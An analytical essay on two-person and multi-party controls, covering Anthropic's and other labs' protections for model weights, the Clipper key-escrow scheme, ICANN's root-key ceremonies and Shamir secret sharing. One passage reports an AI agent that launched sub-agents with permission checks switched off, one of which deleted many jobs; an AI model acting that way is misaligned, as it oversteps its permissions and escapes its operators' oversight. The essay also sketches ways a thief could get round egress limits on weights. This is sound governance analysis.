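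The Defense Department's inspector general checked the NSA's progress in 2016. The agency had introduced two-person controls for its data centres and machine rooms, but it did not consistently lock the server racks inside them. It had not effectively reduced the number of users with special privileges or fully deployed the software meant to monitor them. It could not establish how many of these users it had in 2014, because the spreadsheet listing them had become corrupted.

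The NSA had strong reason to implement the two-person rule properly after one of the worst leaks in its history, but three years later it still hadn't finished. Outsiders know this only because an inspector general with the legal right to investigate did so, and a redacted version of his report became public in 2017. AI companies have no inspector general, and they mostly choose their own auditors and decide how much of the findings to publish.

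### Anthropic's controls for model weights

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons, including biological ones. Some of the new protections filter what the model tells users. The others, more than 100 security controls, are meant to stop people from stealing the model's weights.

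Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two-party authorization for access to model weights. An employee proves her identity with a physical security key and gives a reason for her request. A second person must approve the request when she makes it, and her access expires automatically after a limited period. A thief who has taken over one employee's account still needs someone else's approval.

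Anthropic's approval rule is weaker than the nuclear rule in one respect. The second missile officer is present throughout, whereas Anthropic's approver judges a request and may then go back to his own work. If the employee who made the request gives a good reason and then does something else, the company has to rely on its monitoring to catch her.

The other controls address some ways around the approval system. Employees' computers run only software on an approved list, which blocks much of the malware that could hijack an account. An engineer might also try to rewrite the approval software, so Anthropic requires additional reviews for some changes to the code behind its security systems. It uses Claude to help review routine changes.

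Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It considers this its most unusual control, and it takes advantage of the weights' size. The time needed to copy a file is

time = size in bits ÷ bits per second

A 2-terabyte model is 16 trillion bits, so copying it at a limit of 10 megabits per second would take 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days. At 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, it would take 27 minutes. The limit gives the security team two and a half weeks to notice the theft, but doesn't prevent it.

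These figures are illustrative, because Anthropic hasn't published its limit and describes the weights only as "multi-terabyte". A thief who found 20 separate routes out, each with its own 10-megabit allowance, could copy the weights in about 22 hours, so the company has to limit total traffic as well as each connection. The thief could also shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely, though this would reduce the model's quality somewhat. A limit on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

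Anthropic called its first version of the limits "preliminary" and expected to tighten them. It also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as remaining work. Some exceptions are unavoidable because the company has to send new models to data centres around the world. Management decides which transfers are legitimate, so the limits do not restrain management.

### The insiders whom the standard leaves out

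Under its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic promises a high level of protection against "most attackers", including criminal groups, corporate spies and its own employees. A footnote limits the employees covered to "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have standing access or can request it for a limited time.

Under this definition, "sophisticated" covers any engineer who may request access, not just a trained spy. The standard therefore doesn't cover the people whom two-party authorization is supposed to check. They still need a colleague's approval, but Anthropic doesn't promise that this will stop them from stealing the weights.

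Anthropic added this exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) calls the change a minor revision. It reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft. It also reasoned that few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk.

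The argument is reasonable for an employee who wants to steal a copy for himself, but weaker for one who would put the weights on the internet, because a single theft would then give everyone an unguarded model. It also concerns only weapons. Someone who worries that Anthropic's own leaders might misuse a model won't be reassured that only a few people could do it.

In 2025 Anthropic said that protection against sophisticated insiders was not warranted. By February 2026 it was giving a different reason for keeping them out of scope. It wrote in a report on the risks of its models that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The second explanation is more useful to outsiders, who can at least ask when the investments will be complete.

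### The 2026 policy and chief executives

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

The second group contains the boldest recommendation on insiders, which applies once AI can replace a company's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic recommends that a developer then be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require controls or monitoring that stop staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around the company's internal rules on using its models.

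But Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. This is a serious argument against pausing development, but a less convincing one against restricting a chief executive's access to the weights, which would probably delay development far less.

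Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Its roadmap sets target dates of 1 January 2027 for this and 1 July 2027 for most items on a longer list of security improvements. Anthropic says these are public goals rather than hard commitments. It thinks AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, so the recommendation about chief executives may become relevant at about the same time.

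Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still treated sophisticated insiders as out of scope and said that no leading AI developer could reliably stop them or the most capable state attackers. Anthropic listed ten controls for weights, including two-party approval, but redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. It is sensible to hide weaknesses from thieves, but the redactions also prevent readers from knowing whether the approval rule has an important exception.

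The same commentary describes an incident that no approval rule would have caught. Anthropic was not logging one employee's use of AI when that employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of some old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out only because of the deletion. It believes this was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it. In a two-person system, the approver vouches for a colleague, but the colleague may then give that access to software that neither of them is monitoring.

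### Whether cloud companies' staff count as insiders

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer Anthropic's Claude models from their data centres, so the weights are there too. In late 2025 a critic argued in a public online discussion that this put Anthropic in breach of its security policy. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, but the critic said an executive at one of these companies could order such a team to extract the weights from machines in the company's own building.

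Anthropic's deputy head of security replied that ASL-3 protections applied in every environment where the company deployed its models, including the cloud. Another employee said the scenario was out of scope because of the May 2025 change on insiders, and doubted that executives at these companies would approve such a theft.

The critic answered that most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. The employee said he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, and that he didn't know why the footnote referred to "systems that process model weights" instead. Under that narrower exclusion, a cloud executive without such authorisation would not count as a sophisticated insider, and the promise about corporate spies would seem to apply to him after all.

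They also disagreed about whether the theft was feasible. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including approval for access and protection against insider threats. Another participant pointed out that Amazon has designed its servers so that its own staff cannot read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in that claim. The critic doubted that such designs would hold against a skilled team with unlimited physical access to the machines.

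The critic showed that two careful readers, one of them at Anthropic, could not agree on whom the promise covered, but he did not show that anyone had taken weights or tried to. The employee said he would push for clearer wording in the next version, but in its February 2026 report Anthropic again defined sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights", without specifying whose employees it meant.

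### Other developers

Most AI companies have disclosed much less. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect unreleased weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), checked what each had published by the end of 2024. For weight security, they looked for evidence of cybersecurity measures, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can reach the weights.

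The average score was 17%, the lowest for any of the eight commitments, and 11 companies scored zero. (The results section gives the average as 22.9%, but the individual scores fit the lower figure.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two of the three points each. Only Anthropic had disclosed an insider-threat programme.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still guard its weights. The companies hadn't promised to publish their security measures, and some barely develop models. Still, at least one company met each of the three criteria, so it is possible to disclose something without showing thieves how to steal the weights.

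OpenAI also uses a version of the two-person rule. In June 2024 it said that several people had to approve any grant of access to the storage holding its research models' weights. It also let its research systems send data only to a fixed list of internet destinations. A company could sensibly combine this restriction with Anthropic's limit on how fast data can leave.

Google DeepMind's first safety framework, from May 2024, included a security level at which nobody outside the core research team could access the weights alone, though the company could make exceptions for business reasons. Its 2025 versions match each dangerous capability to a level on RAND's security scale. From these levels, outsiders can learn how strong the protection should be, but not whether a second person must approve access. Google DeepMind's account doesn't explain who could suspend the rules.

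### Two people with one employer

The requester and the approver usually work for the same company and often know each other. Suppose one employee in 100 would approve an improper request. If the system picks the approver at random, a dishonest requester has a 1% chance of success. If he can choose among 50 colleagues, the chance that at least one would agree is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. He still has to find that person without alarming the others, but being able to choose helps him a lot. In its public descriptions, Anthropic calls for "a second party" or "a second employee" but does not specify who chooses that person.

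Random selection doesn't protect against management. An executive can appoint both people, tell them that a request is legitimate, or replace an approver who refuses. Dividing a key mathematically would not help if the same executive appointed everyone who held a share. The executive could also change the rule openly. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's mission. The board's approval is a check on a chief executive acting alone, but it covers the policy document, not the settings of the approval software.

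*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the rewrite by a member of the company, acknowledges that Anthropic could always revise its policy, though readers easily got the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter writer thezvi objects that Anthropic now promises to make good arguments for safety and also decides which arguments are good. The policy provides for outside reviewers in some cases, and for a yearly outside check that the company has followed its main procedures, but neither would necessarily reveal that two employees had approved something improper on their superiors' instructions.

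Even so, the rule makes it harder for management to copy the weights improperly. An executive who could have copied them herself now needs other people, and any of them may refuse, keep evidence or talk. If each employee independently has a one in ten chance of exposing an improper order, an order that involves two of them has a 19% chance of being exposed. Executives will pick people they expect to keep quiet, which lowers that chance.

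Employees are more likely to refuse if they can do so safely. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. If the complaint is about the officer responsible for the policy, at least one board member must receive it. The policy has no matching provision for complaints about the chief executive.

A developer could strengthen the two-person rule by requiring one of the two approvals to come from someone its management can't appoint or dismiss. That person would need to understand the requests well enough to spot a bad one, as the second missile officer does, and be available at any hour in case a model fails.

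## The Clipper chip: keys split between two government agencies

In April 1993 the US government announced a chip called Clipper that would let Americans encrypt their phone calls but still allow the police to decrypt them. Two agencies would each keep one part of the key to a call, so that neither could listen in alone. Depositing a key with a third party, who releases it only under stated conditions, is called key escrow. An AI developer could likewise deposit the key to its stored chats or weights, and would then need an outsider's consent to open them.

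In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted the conversation. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the NSA hurriedly designed a replacement. The government agreed to buy many of the new devices in return for AT&T's cooperation, as Matt Blaze, who was a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011).

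### How investigators would open a call

*Key Escrowing Today* (1994), by Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid, describes the system in detail. Smid managed the programme, and Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, was one of its outside reviewers. The paper lists the system's safeguards but expressly does not assess how effective they were.

1. In a secure room, a computer gave each chip a serial number and its own secret 80-bit key, the unit key. It also split the unit key into two parts, and officers from the two agencies carried these away on floppy disks.
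2. When two people made a secure call, their devices agreed on a session key, which encrypted that call alone.
3. Each chip also sent a 128-bit "law enforcement access field". This held the session key, encrypted with the chip's unit key, plus the serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number that the receiving chip used to test whether the field was genuine. Another key, common to all the chips, encrypted the whole field.
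4. Investigators with a wiretap opened the field with the common key, read the serial number and sent it to both agencies, certifying that the wiretap was lawful.
5. Officers brought the two parts to the investigators' decryption machine, which combined them into the unit key, recovered the session key and decrypted the call.
6. When the authorisation expired, the investigators had to erase the unit key and send the agencies confirmation.

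When Denning and Smid wrote, the agencies had not yet released a key for a real investigation.

The computer did not simply cut the key in half. It chose a first part at random, as long as the key itself, and compared the two bit by bit. Where the bits matched it wrote 0 in the second part, and where they differed it wrote 1. Engineers call this operation exclusive-or, or XOR. With a four-bit key it looks like this:

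| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Key | 1011 |
| First part, chosen at random | 0110 |
| Second part | 1101 |

Comparing the two parts in the same way gives back 1011. But someone who has only one part learns nothing about the key, because the other part could be any of 16 values, and each would produce a different key. If the computer had instead cut the key into 10 and 11, someone with one half would have only four keys left to try. At Clipper's real key length, someone with half the key would have about a trillion keys left to try, while someone with one XOR part would have about a trillion trillion.

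Splitting a key protected it only while the parts were apart. Denning explained in an April 1993 summary (forwarded to a mailing list in psl, 1993, *They've decided that we should just trust them*) that a third disk held the whole unit keys for programming the chips. Staff would then discard everything in the vault, and might destroy the laptop to be sure. A year later, Denning and Smid described a procedure in which officers ran a program to erase the keys and locked the hard disks in a safe that neither agency could open alone.

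NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) concedes that the designers had not built two-party control into the chip, and that "administrative controls" would have to provide it. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets technical standards for the government.) An industry organisation that commented on the draft pointed out that a chip's unit key could decrypt every call the chip had ever encrypted or ever would. NIST replied that controlling the key's use was a matter for the escrow procedures. So an investigator with a one-month wiretap got a key that could decrypt years of calls, and the safeguard was a rule that he erase the key.

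### Two agencies under one president

In 1993 the White House promised in its *Statement by the Press Secretary* that "two independent entities" would hold the keys. Denning's summary suggested that one or both entities might be outside the government. But in February 1994 the attorney general chose NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, and a division of the Treasury, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994).

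Both agencies belonged to the executive branch, as did the FBI, the first intended user of the keys. The Justice Department, which oversees the FBI, wrote the release rules and was to audit compliance with them. NIST ran the programme and held half of each key. Two departments are harder to corrupt secretly than one, so the split was a real obstacle to a rogue agent or a dishonest clerk, but a much weaker one to a president, who could replace the heads of both.

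The agencies also had little to decide, because the procedures specified that they "shall release" their parts of the key once they received a proper certification. Investigators would have risked little by breaking the procedures, because under the rules of the U.S. Department of Justice (1994) a violation gave a defendant no grounds to exclude wiretap evidence that was otherwise lawful.

Some members of the public had objected that the government could not act as an independent escrow agent. NIST answered that the technical benefits did not depend on who held the keys. That is true of the encryption, but the keys were split so that either holder could refuse to release its part, and whether a holder would refuse depends on who it is. NIST also told the Senate that officials were considering holders outside the Cabinet departments.

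### Blaze's discovery and the end of Clipper

The NSA lent Blaze a card containing a related chip and agreed to let him publish what he found. In 1994 he showed that the 16-bit checksum was too short to enforce the scheme. It had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could find an access field by trial and error that the receiving chip would accept but investigators couldn't use. The user would then have the NSA's strong encryption without the escrow.

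Denning and Smid estimated that this would take about 42 minutes on average, too long for a phone call but not for e-mail, and said that later cards would block it. NIST (1994) insisted that the design had met its basic objective. Blaze had found that the people the scheme was meant to restrain could get around it using equipment in their possession, though he had not found a way to steal anyone's keys.

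Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed anyway. Encryption in software was becoming almost free, but Clipper required a special chip. Only AT&T made a full product with it, at more than $1,000 a device. The government was the only major customer, and most of its devices sat unopened in storage for over ten years, according to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*. NIST had estimated that escrow would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. With 10,000 devices in use, the running cost would have been $1,600 per device each year.

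Clipper had little support outside the government. NIST received 298 comments on the draft standard from industry groups and individuals, nearly all hostile. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had collected 225 of these, so they were not a random sample. But seven federal bodies also complained that the government had not published enough detail.

Critics asked why criminals would choose encryption that the police could open. Clipper was voluntary, and the administration had said it would not propose a law restricting other kinds of encryption. But companies needed a licence to sell strong encryption abroad, and the administration used these export controls to promote escrow for the rest of the decade. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* records that businesses saw some use for spare keys in case they lost their own, but objected to the government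 having a role in choosing who held them. By 2000 the government had relaxed the controls and given up on escrow.

### The argument over built-in access

Officials had a serious case for Clipper. Courts could already authorise wiretaps, which Denning and Smid call essential in many cases of organised crime, drug trafficking and terrorism, and encryption threatened to make those wiretaps useless. Clipper gave the police no new legal powers. It would also have improved most people's privacy, since ordinary phones had almost no protection. Two decades later the FBI's director, James Comey, revived the argument, saying he wanted a "front door" with clear legal rules rather than a secret back door.

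In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997), eleven cryptographers and security experts argued that any such system opens a path to the data that would not otherwise exist. The people who run the system can abuse it, and a company or government may do so as a matter of policy. The stored keys are also an attractive target, because one theft can expose many people. Splitting keys reduces these risks but at least doubles the agents' costs, since each part is as long as the whole key and needs the same protection.

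They were most worried about complexity. The United States had over 17,000 law enforcement agencies that might ask for keys. The government wanted an answer within two hours, day or night, so a clerk authenticating a court order from an unfamiliar police department would sometimes accept a forgery.

*Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), written by most of the same experts, added that companies were increasingly deleting session keys straight after use, so that a thief who broke in later could not read old messages. Escrow conflicts with this practice because it requires somebody to keep the means of reading them. The paper also argued that the demand for rapid access would make it impractical to split keys or store them offline, as engineers normally would with anything so valuable.

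Wiretapping systems have also been abused. In 2004 and 2005, unknown eavesdroppers used the lawful-access feature of a Vodafone switch to listen to about 100 senior Greek officials, including the prime minister. At Telecom Italia, insiders appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people over a decade.

The two sides disagreed partly about how much the police stood to lose. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years investigators would be able to understand at most 40% of wiretaps, a prediction that proved badly wrong. Blaze reports that in 2010 investigators met encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps, and that the encryption never stopped them getting the evidence. But the 2010 figures leave out wiretaps that the police never attempted because they expected encryption. They also predate the spread of encryption to everyday messaging apps, which gave Comey more reason to worry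 than his predecessors had.

Stronger evidence about the risks came in 2024, when Chinese state-backed hackers known as Salt Typhoon broke into several US phone companies. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced that November that the hackers had stolen call records and copied some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. A foreign spy service can use such information to learn which of its agents the FBI is watching. The hackers did not steal escrowed keys, and the two agencies did not say that they had got in through wiretap systems, so the case supports the warning about concentrated targets more than the rest of the argument. CISA later advised officials at high risk to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, which keeps phone companies, and therefore wiretappers, from reading the messages.

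### Which objections apply to an AI developer

The government designed Clipper to preserve access that encryption would otherwise have ended. A developer would use escrow to give up access it already has, so the first objection from 1997 mostly doesn't apply. The developer holds the key today, so handing it over without keeping a copy transfers the existing means of reading the chats and doesn't create a new one. If the developer does keep a copy, thieves have one more place to steal the key from, and customers are worse off than before.

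Scale is also less of a problem. A custodian would deal with one company and a small team of reviewers it could get to know, rather than thousands of police forces. It could also tell a customer whenever it released the key to her chats, unless a court forbade it. The police needed to use Clipper's keys secretly, and Abelson and colleagues pointed out in 1997 that this secrecy excluded the person most likely to notice misuse.

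The objections about insiders and cost also apply here. A custodian has employees who can be careless or corrupt, and somebody must pay it, most likely the developer it is supposed to restrain. The 1997 group also warned that an escrow agent might relax its security, go bankrupt or be bought by a competitor while it still held the keys. These risks matter more for weights a company keeps for years than for chats it deletes after 30 days. If a company doesn't need the chats, deleting them is safer than any escrow.

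A two-part key also fails if either part is lost. Clipper's agencies kept four copies of each part, in two places. Other schemes need only some of the holders to unlock the key, so they can still work if one holder's part is lost.

Escrow also cannot cover a model in daily use, because the servers need readable weights to answer customers. A developer could instead deposit the key to a retired model or an archive of chats. To avoid Clipper's problem of two holders under one authority, it would need only one holder that it did not control, because either holder can block access by refusing. The developer could keep the other part of the key itself.

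### The copy that stays behind

Escrowing a key does not restrict anyone who keeps a copy of the key or of the unencrypted data. Suppose a company splits the key 1011 into 0110 and 1101 and gives each part to a different custodian, but an engineer has the whole key in an old backup. The company can still read everything, and both custodians can truthfully report that nobody has asked for their part. Those reports would make customers more confident in the escrow even though it does not limit the company's access.

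A custodian can test that the deposited key opens the archive, but not that it is the only copy. Clipper's officers tried to prevent other copies by attending the programming sessions and erasing the keys afterwards. A developer could go further and let the custodians create the keys, using public-key encryption, in which one key locks data and a different one unlocks it. The custodians could give the developer only the locking key, so that it never had an unlocking key to copy.

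The 1997 group thought a similar design for police access was among the least robust, because anyone who stole the single unlocking key could read everything. The custodians could limit the damage by making a new pair of keys every day and destroying each unlocking key when that day's chats expired.

This still leaves the unencrypted text unprotected. The model has to read a chat in order to answer it, so the developer's servers hold a readable version for at least a few seconds. In that time, the developer's software could save the chat to a debugging file or a training dataset before encrypting the official copy with the custodians' key, and the custodians would see nothing wrong. To rule this out, someone outside the company would have to check what software the servers were running when the chat arrived.

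## The internet's root key: control by several independent keyholders

Clipper's two keyholders both answered to the president. ICANN, the California nonprofit that coordinates internet names and addresses, has volunteers from outside the organisation help guard its most important key.

The domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as example.org into the numerical address of a server. Someone who can forge its answers can send a bank's customers to a fake site. An extension called DNSSEC guards against this with digital signatures. The owner of a private key produces the signatures, and anyone can check them with the matching public key.

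The top level of the system is the root zone, a list of where to find .com, .org and the other top-level domains. Verisign, an American company, has a working key that signs this list every day. ICANN has the root key, which signs the public half of Verisign's working key. Computers that check signatures store the public half of the root key and trust whatever it vouches for, as IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* explains. (IANA is the part of ICANN that manages the root.)

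Anyone who could secretly use the root key could approve their own working key and forge the address of any site, though they would still have to get the forged answers to their victims. Governments and companies that distrust one another all rely on this key, so none would want any organisation to be able to use it alone.

### A key ceremony

ICANN keeps the root key at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Each site stores the key in hardware security modules, sealed devices that produce signatures without revealing the key. The modules never connect to a network and can destroy the key if someone tampers with them, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). They release copies of the key for backup and for the other site, but only in encrypted form.

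About four times a year, staff and volunteers meet at one of the sites for a key ceremony. A month or two before each ceremony, Verisign sends the public keys for the next quarter, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). One safe holds the modules, and a second holds deposit boxes containing the smartcards that activate them. APNIC's *DNS security and key ceremonies* (2021) explains that opening each box takes two metal keys, one kept by IANA and the other by a volunteer called a crypto officer. Each site has seven crypto officers, and activating a module takes the cards of any three.

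IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the PIN of every card to 11223344. The policy is public, so the PIN keeps nobody out, and the boxes that hold the cards protect them instead.

Staff follow a published script while cameras stream the event, and anyone present can object. The module signs the list of keys. Each signature is valid for at most 21 days, so the module produces several to cover three months. Staff then switch the module off and seal it in a numbered bag. ICANN posts the video, logs and software online, and an outside firm audits the process.

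Seven other volunteers, called recovery key share holders, have cards for use after a disaster. Any five of them together can rebuild the key that decrypts the backups.

### The faulty safe and the pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, staff tried to replace the lock on a safe and found that the safe would not open. A locksmith had to drill for about 20 hours over two days, and set off some of the lock's defences against burglars. *Root KSK Management in 2020*, by Kim Davies (2020), who runs IANA, lists the questions staff faced, including whether they could finish before the volunteers had to fly home. They held the ceremony four days late.

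The delay did no harm, but it confirmed that ICANN can force open a safe in its own building. ICANN had earlier drilled out the deposit boxes of two volunteers who resigned.

The pandemic was a harder test. Without new signatures by July 2020, computers that check DNSSEC would have started rejecting genuine answers, and ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) warned of failures worldwide. So in April, ICANN held a ceremony with only its own staff in the room. Four crypto officers sent their credentials to stand-ins in Los Angeles and took part by video. The module signed nine months of keys instead of three, to avoid another meeting that year. An internal committee had revised the rules to allow this on 6 April, and the board had approved the plan on 16 April.

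Sergey Myasoedov objected on a mailing list that staff could do anything with the key without the volunteers, and that the volunteers' presence was the only source of confidence in the process. Davies (2020) replied in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* that confidence should also come from the audits and the published footage.

Myasoedov was right about what staff could physically do. ICANN had designed both sites to allow staff-only ceremonies in an emergency. The crypto officers hold keys to boxes on ICANN's premises, not pieces of the root key. The officers make it hard for anyone to use the root key secretly, but they can't prevent ICANN from using it.

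Davies writes that the design is mainly meant to prevent undetected access, because ICANN can replace a key once it knows someone has misused it. A planned replacement takes years. ICANN generated the newest root key in April 2024 and switched to it on 11 October 2026. It then received reports that the change had affected some systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). In an emergency, ICANN could switch keys sooner if it had already published a spare.

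### Shamir's scheme

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret among n people so that any k of them can recover it and any smaller group learns nothing about it. By contrast, recovering a Clipper key always required both parts.

The simplest version uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. A dealer chooses a line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number and gives each holder one point on it. Any two holders can work out the line and see where it crosses the axis. A holder with one point can't, because lines through that point cross the axis at every possible height.

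Computers do this with whole numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime number. If the prime is 17, then 21 becomes 4, and −12 becomes 5. Suppose the secret is 11 and the dealer picks the slope 5 at random:

f(x) = 11 + 5x (mod 17)

The first holder gets f(1) = 16. The second gets f(2) = 21, which becomes 4, and the third gets f(3) = 26, which becomes 9. The three shares are (1, 16), (2, 4) and (3, 9).

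If the first two holders meet, they subtract to find the slope, 4 − 16 = −12, which becomes 5. They then go back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 and get 16 − 5 = 11. The second and third holders would find the slope 9 − 4 = 5, go back two steps from x = 2 to x = 0 and get 4 − 10 = −6, which also becomes 11.

The first holder alone knows only that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 16. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 16, 1 with a slope of 15, and so on up to 16 with a slope of 0. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to pick any slope, so the share gives its holder no reason to favour any secret. Taking remainders is essential because, with ordinary numbers and a positive slope, the holder would know that the secret was below 16.

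For a higher threshold, the dealer uses a curve with more random coefficients:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p)

Here s is the secret and p is a prime larger than any possible secret. It takes k points to determine the curve, and with fewer, every value of s still fits. The holders can calculate s directly by multiplying each share yᵢ by a number that depends only on which holders are present, then adding the results:

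s = Σ yᵢ × Π xⱼ ÷ (xⱼ − xᵢ) (mod p)

The product runs over all the other holders j. For the first two holders in the example, the multipliers are 2 ÷ (2 − 1) = 2 and 1 ÷ (1 − 2) = −1, so s = 2 × 16 − 4 = 28, which reduces to 11 modulo 17.

The dealer has the whole secret from the start, and the computer that combines the shares has it at the end, so either could keep a copy.

### Decrypting without assembling the key

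In threshold decryption, no one ever has the whole key. Each holder uses a share to do part of the decryption, and the group combines the results. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira describe in *REACTIVE* how online voting systems use this method to keep ballots secret from election officials.

In a small example, each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. One holder secretly chooses 4 and another secretly chooses 6. They publish 2⁴ = 16 and 2⁶ = 64, which becomes 18. Multiplying 16 by 18 gives 288, which becomes 12, their public key. The matching private key is 4 + 6 = 10, but neither holder needs to know it.

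To encrypt the message 5, a sender picks a random number, say 3, and sends two numbers. One is 2³ = 8. The other is 5 × 12³, which becomes 15. The first holder calculates 8⁴, which becomes 2, and the second calculates 8⁶, which becomes 13. The product of their answers is 26, which becomes 3, and 15 ÷ 3 = 5. The holders have decrypted this message without revealing anything that would decrypt the next one. (Anyone could guess numbers this small, so real systems use enormous ones.)

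Decryption in this version requires every holder. The holders can divide their secrets among themselves by Shamir's method so that any k of them can decrypt. Threshold signing works similarly, with each holder producing part of a signature. ICANN does not use threshold signing for the root key, which every module stores in full.

Holders can cheat while creating the key. After the first holder publishes 16, the second could publish 8 instead of a number based on her own secret. The public key would then be 16 × 8 = 128, which becomes 13. She would choose 8 because she knows that 2⁷ also becomes 13, so she could decrypt everything alone with the private key 7. The usual remedy is to make each holder prove that she knows the secret behind the number she publishes. Benaloh and colleagues found that one published voting protocol had overlooked this kind of attack.

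### What independence is worth

Suppose a developer gives shares of a key to five holders, any three of whom can use it, and each would help the developer's management break the rules with an independent probability of 0.1. The chance that at least three would help is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

or about 0.9%. If all five work for the developer and do as they are told, management's decision settles the matter. Even one or two obedient employees make a large difference:

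| Holders who obey the developer | Chance that it can use the key |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 5.2% |
| 2 | 27.1% |
| 3 or more | 100% |

ICANN does well by this standard. Its volunteers can't be affiliated with ICANN or Verisign, and the 14 current crypto officers come from 13 countries, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*. But under IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, ICANN chooses them and can dismiss those who miss too many ceremonies. They are at least unpaid, so they don't depend on ICANN for a salary.

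Keyholders with different employers may still all depend on the same software. Benaloh and colleagues report that election trustees usually press the buttons they are told to press, on devices the organiser supplies. In Franklin County, Idaho, in 2022, ordinary citizens served as trustees. Each device needed its trustee's fingerprint, but the election administrator kept the devices in safes, along with spare copies of the keys on thumb drives, so the scheme did little to restrain the administrator.

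An organiser may want spare copies of the trustees' keys even with no intention of spying on anyone, because voters are likely to blame the organiser if a trustee loses one.

### The cryptographers who lost a key

In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), an academic society for cryptographers, finished a month of online voting for its leadership but could not read the result. The voting system, Helios, needed the keys of all three trustees. One trustee, the Google researcher Moti Yung, had lost his, and there was no spare copy.

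The association annulled the election and immediately began another. It called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" in a statement quoted in Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025). For the new vote, any two of the three keys would be enough. The association also promised a written procedure for looking after keys, and Yung resigned as a trustee, according to heise online's *WTF*.

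It had required all three keys so that no two trustees could secretly read the votes, and the new rule gives up that protection. Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of losing a key and, separately, a 10% chance of being willing to collude:

| Keys needed | Chance that losses lock everyone out | Chance that enough holders collude |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |

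On these invented figures, three of five is safer than two of three in both respects, but the association would have to find two more trustees. If it were locked out, it could repeat its election. A developer that locked itself out of the only copy of a model would have to train it again, so it would be more tempted to keep a spare key.

### Chats and weights

A developer could encrypt an archive of chats or a retired model so that opening it required three of five outside keyholders. If no spare copy existed, this would restrict the developer more than ICANN's scheme restricts ICANN, which can have a locksmith drill open its keyholders' boxes. The developer would have no similar way into an encrypted file.

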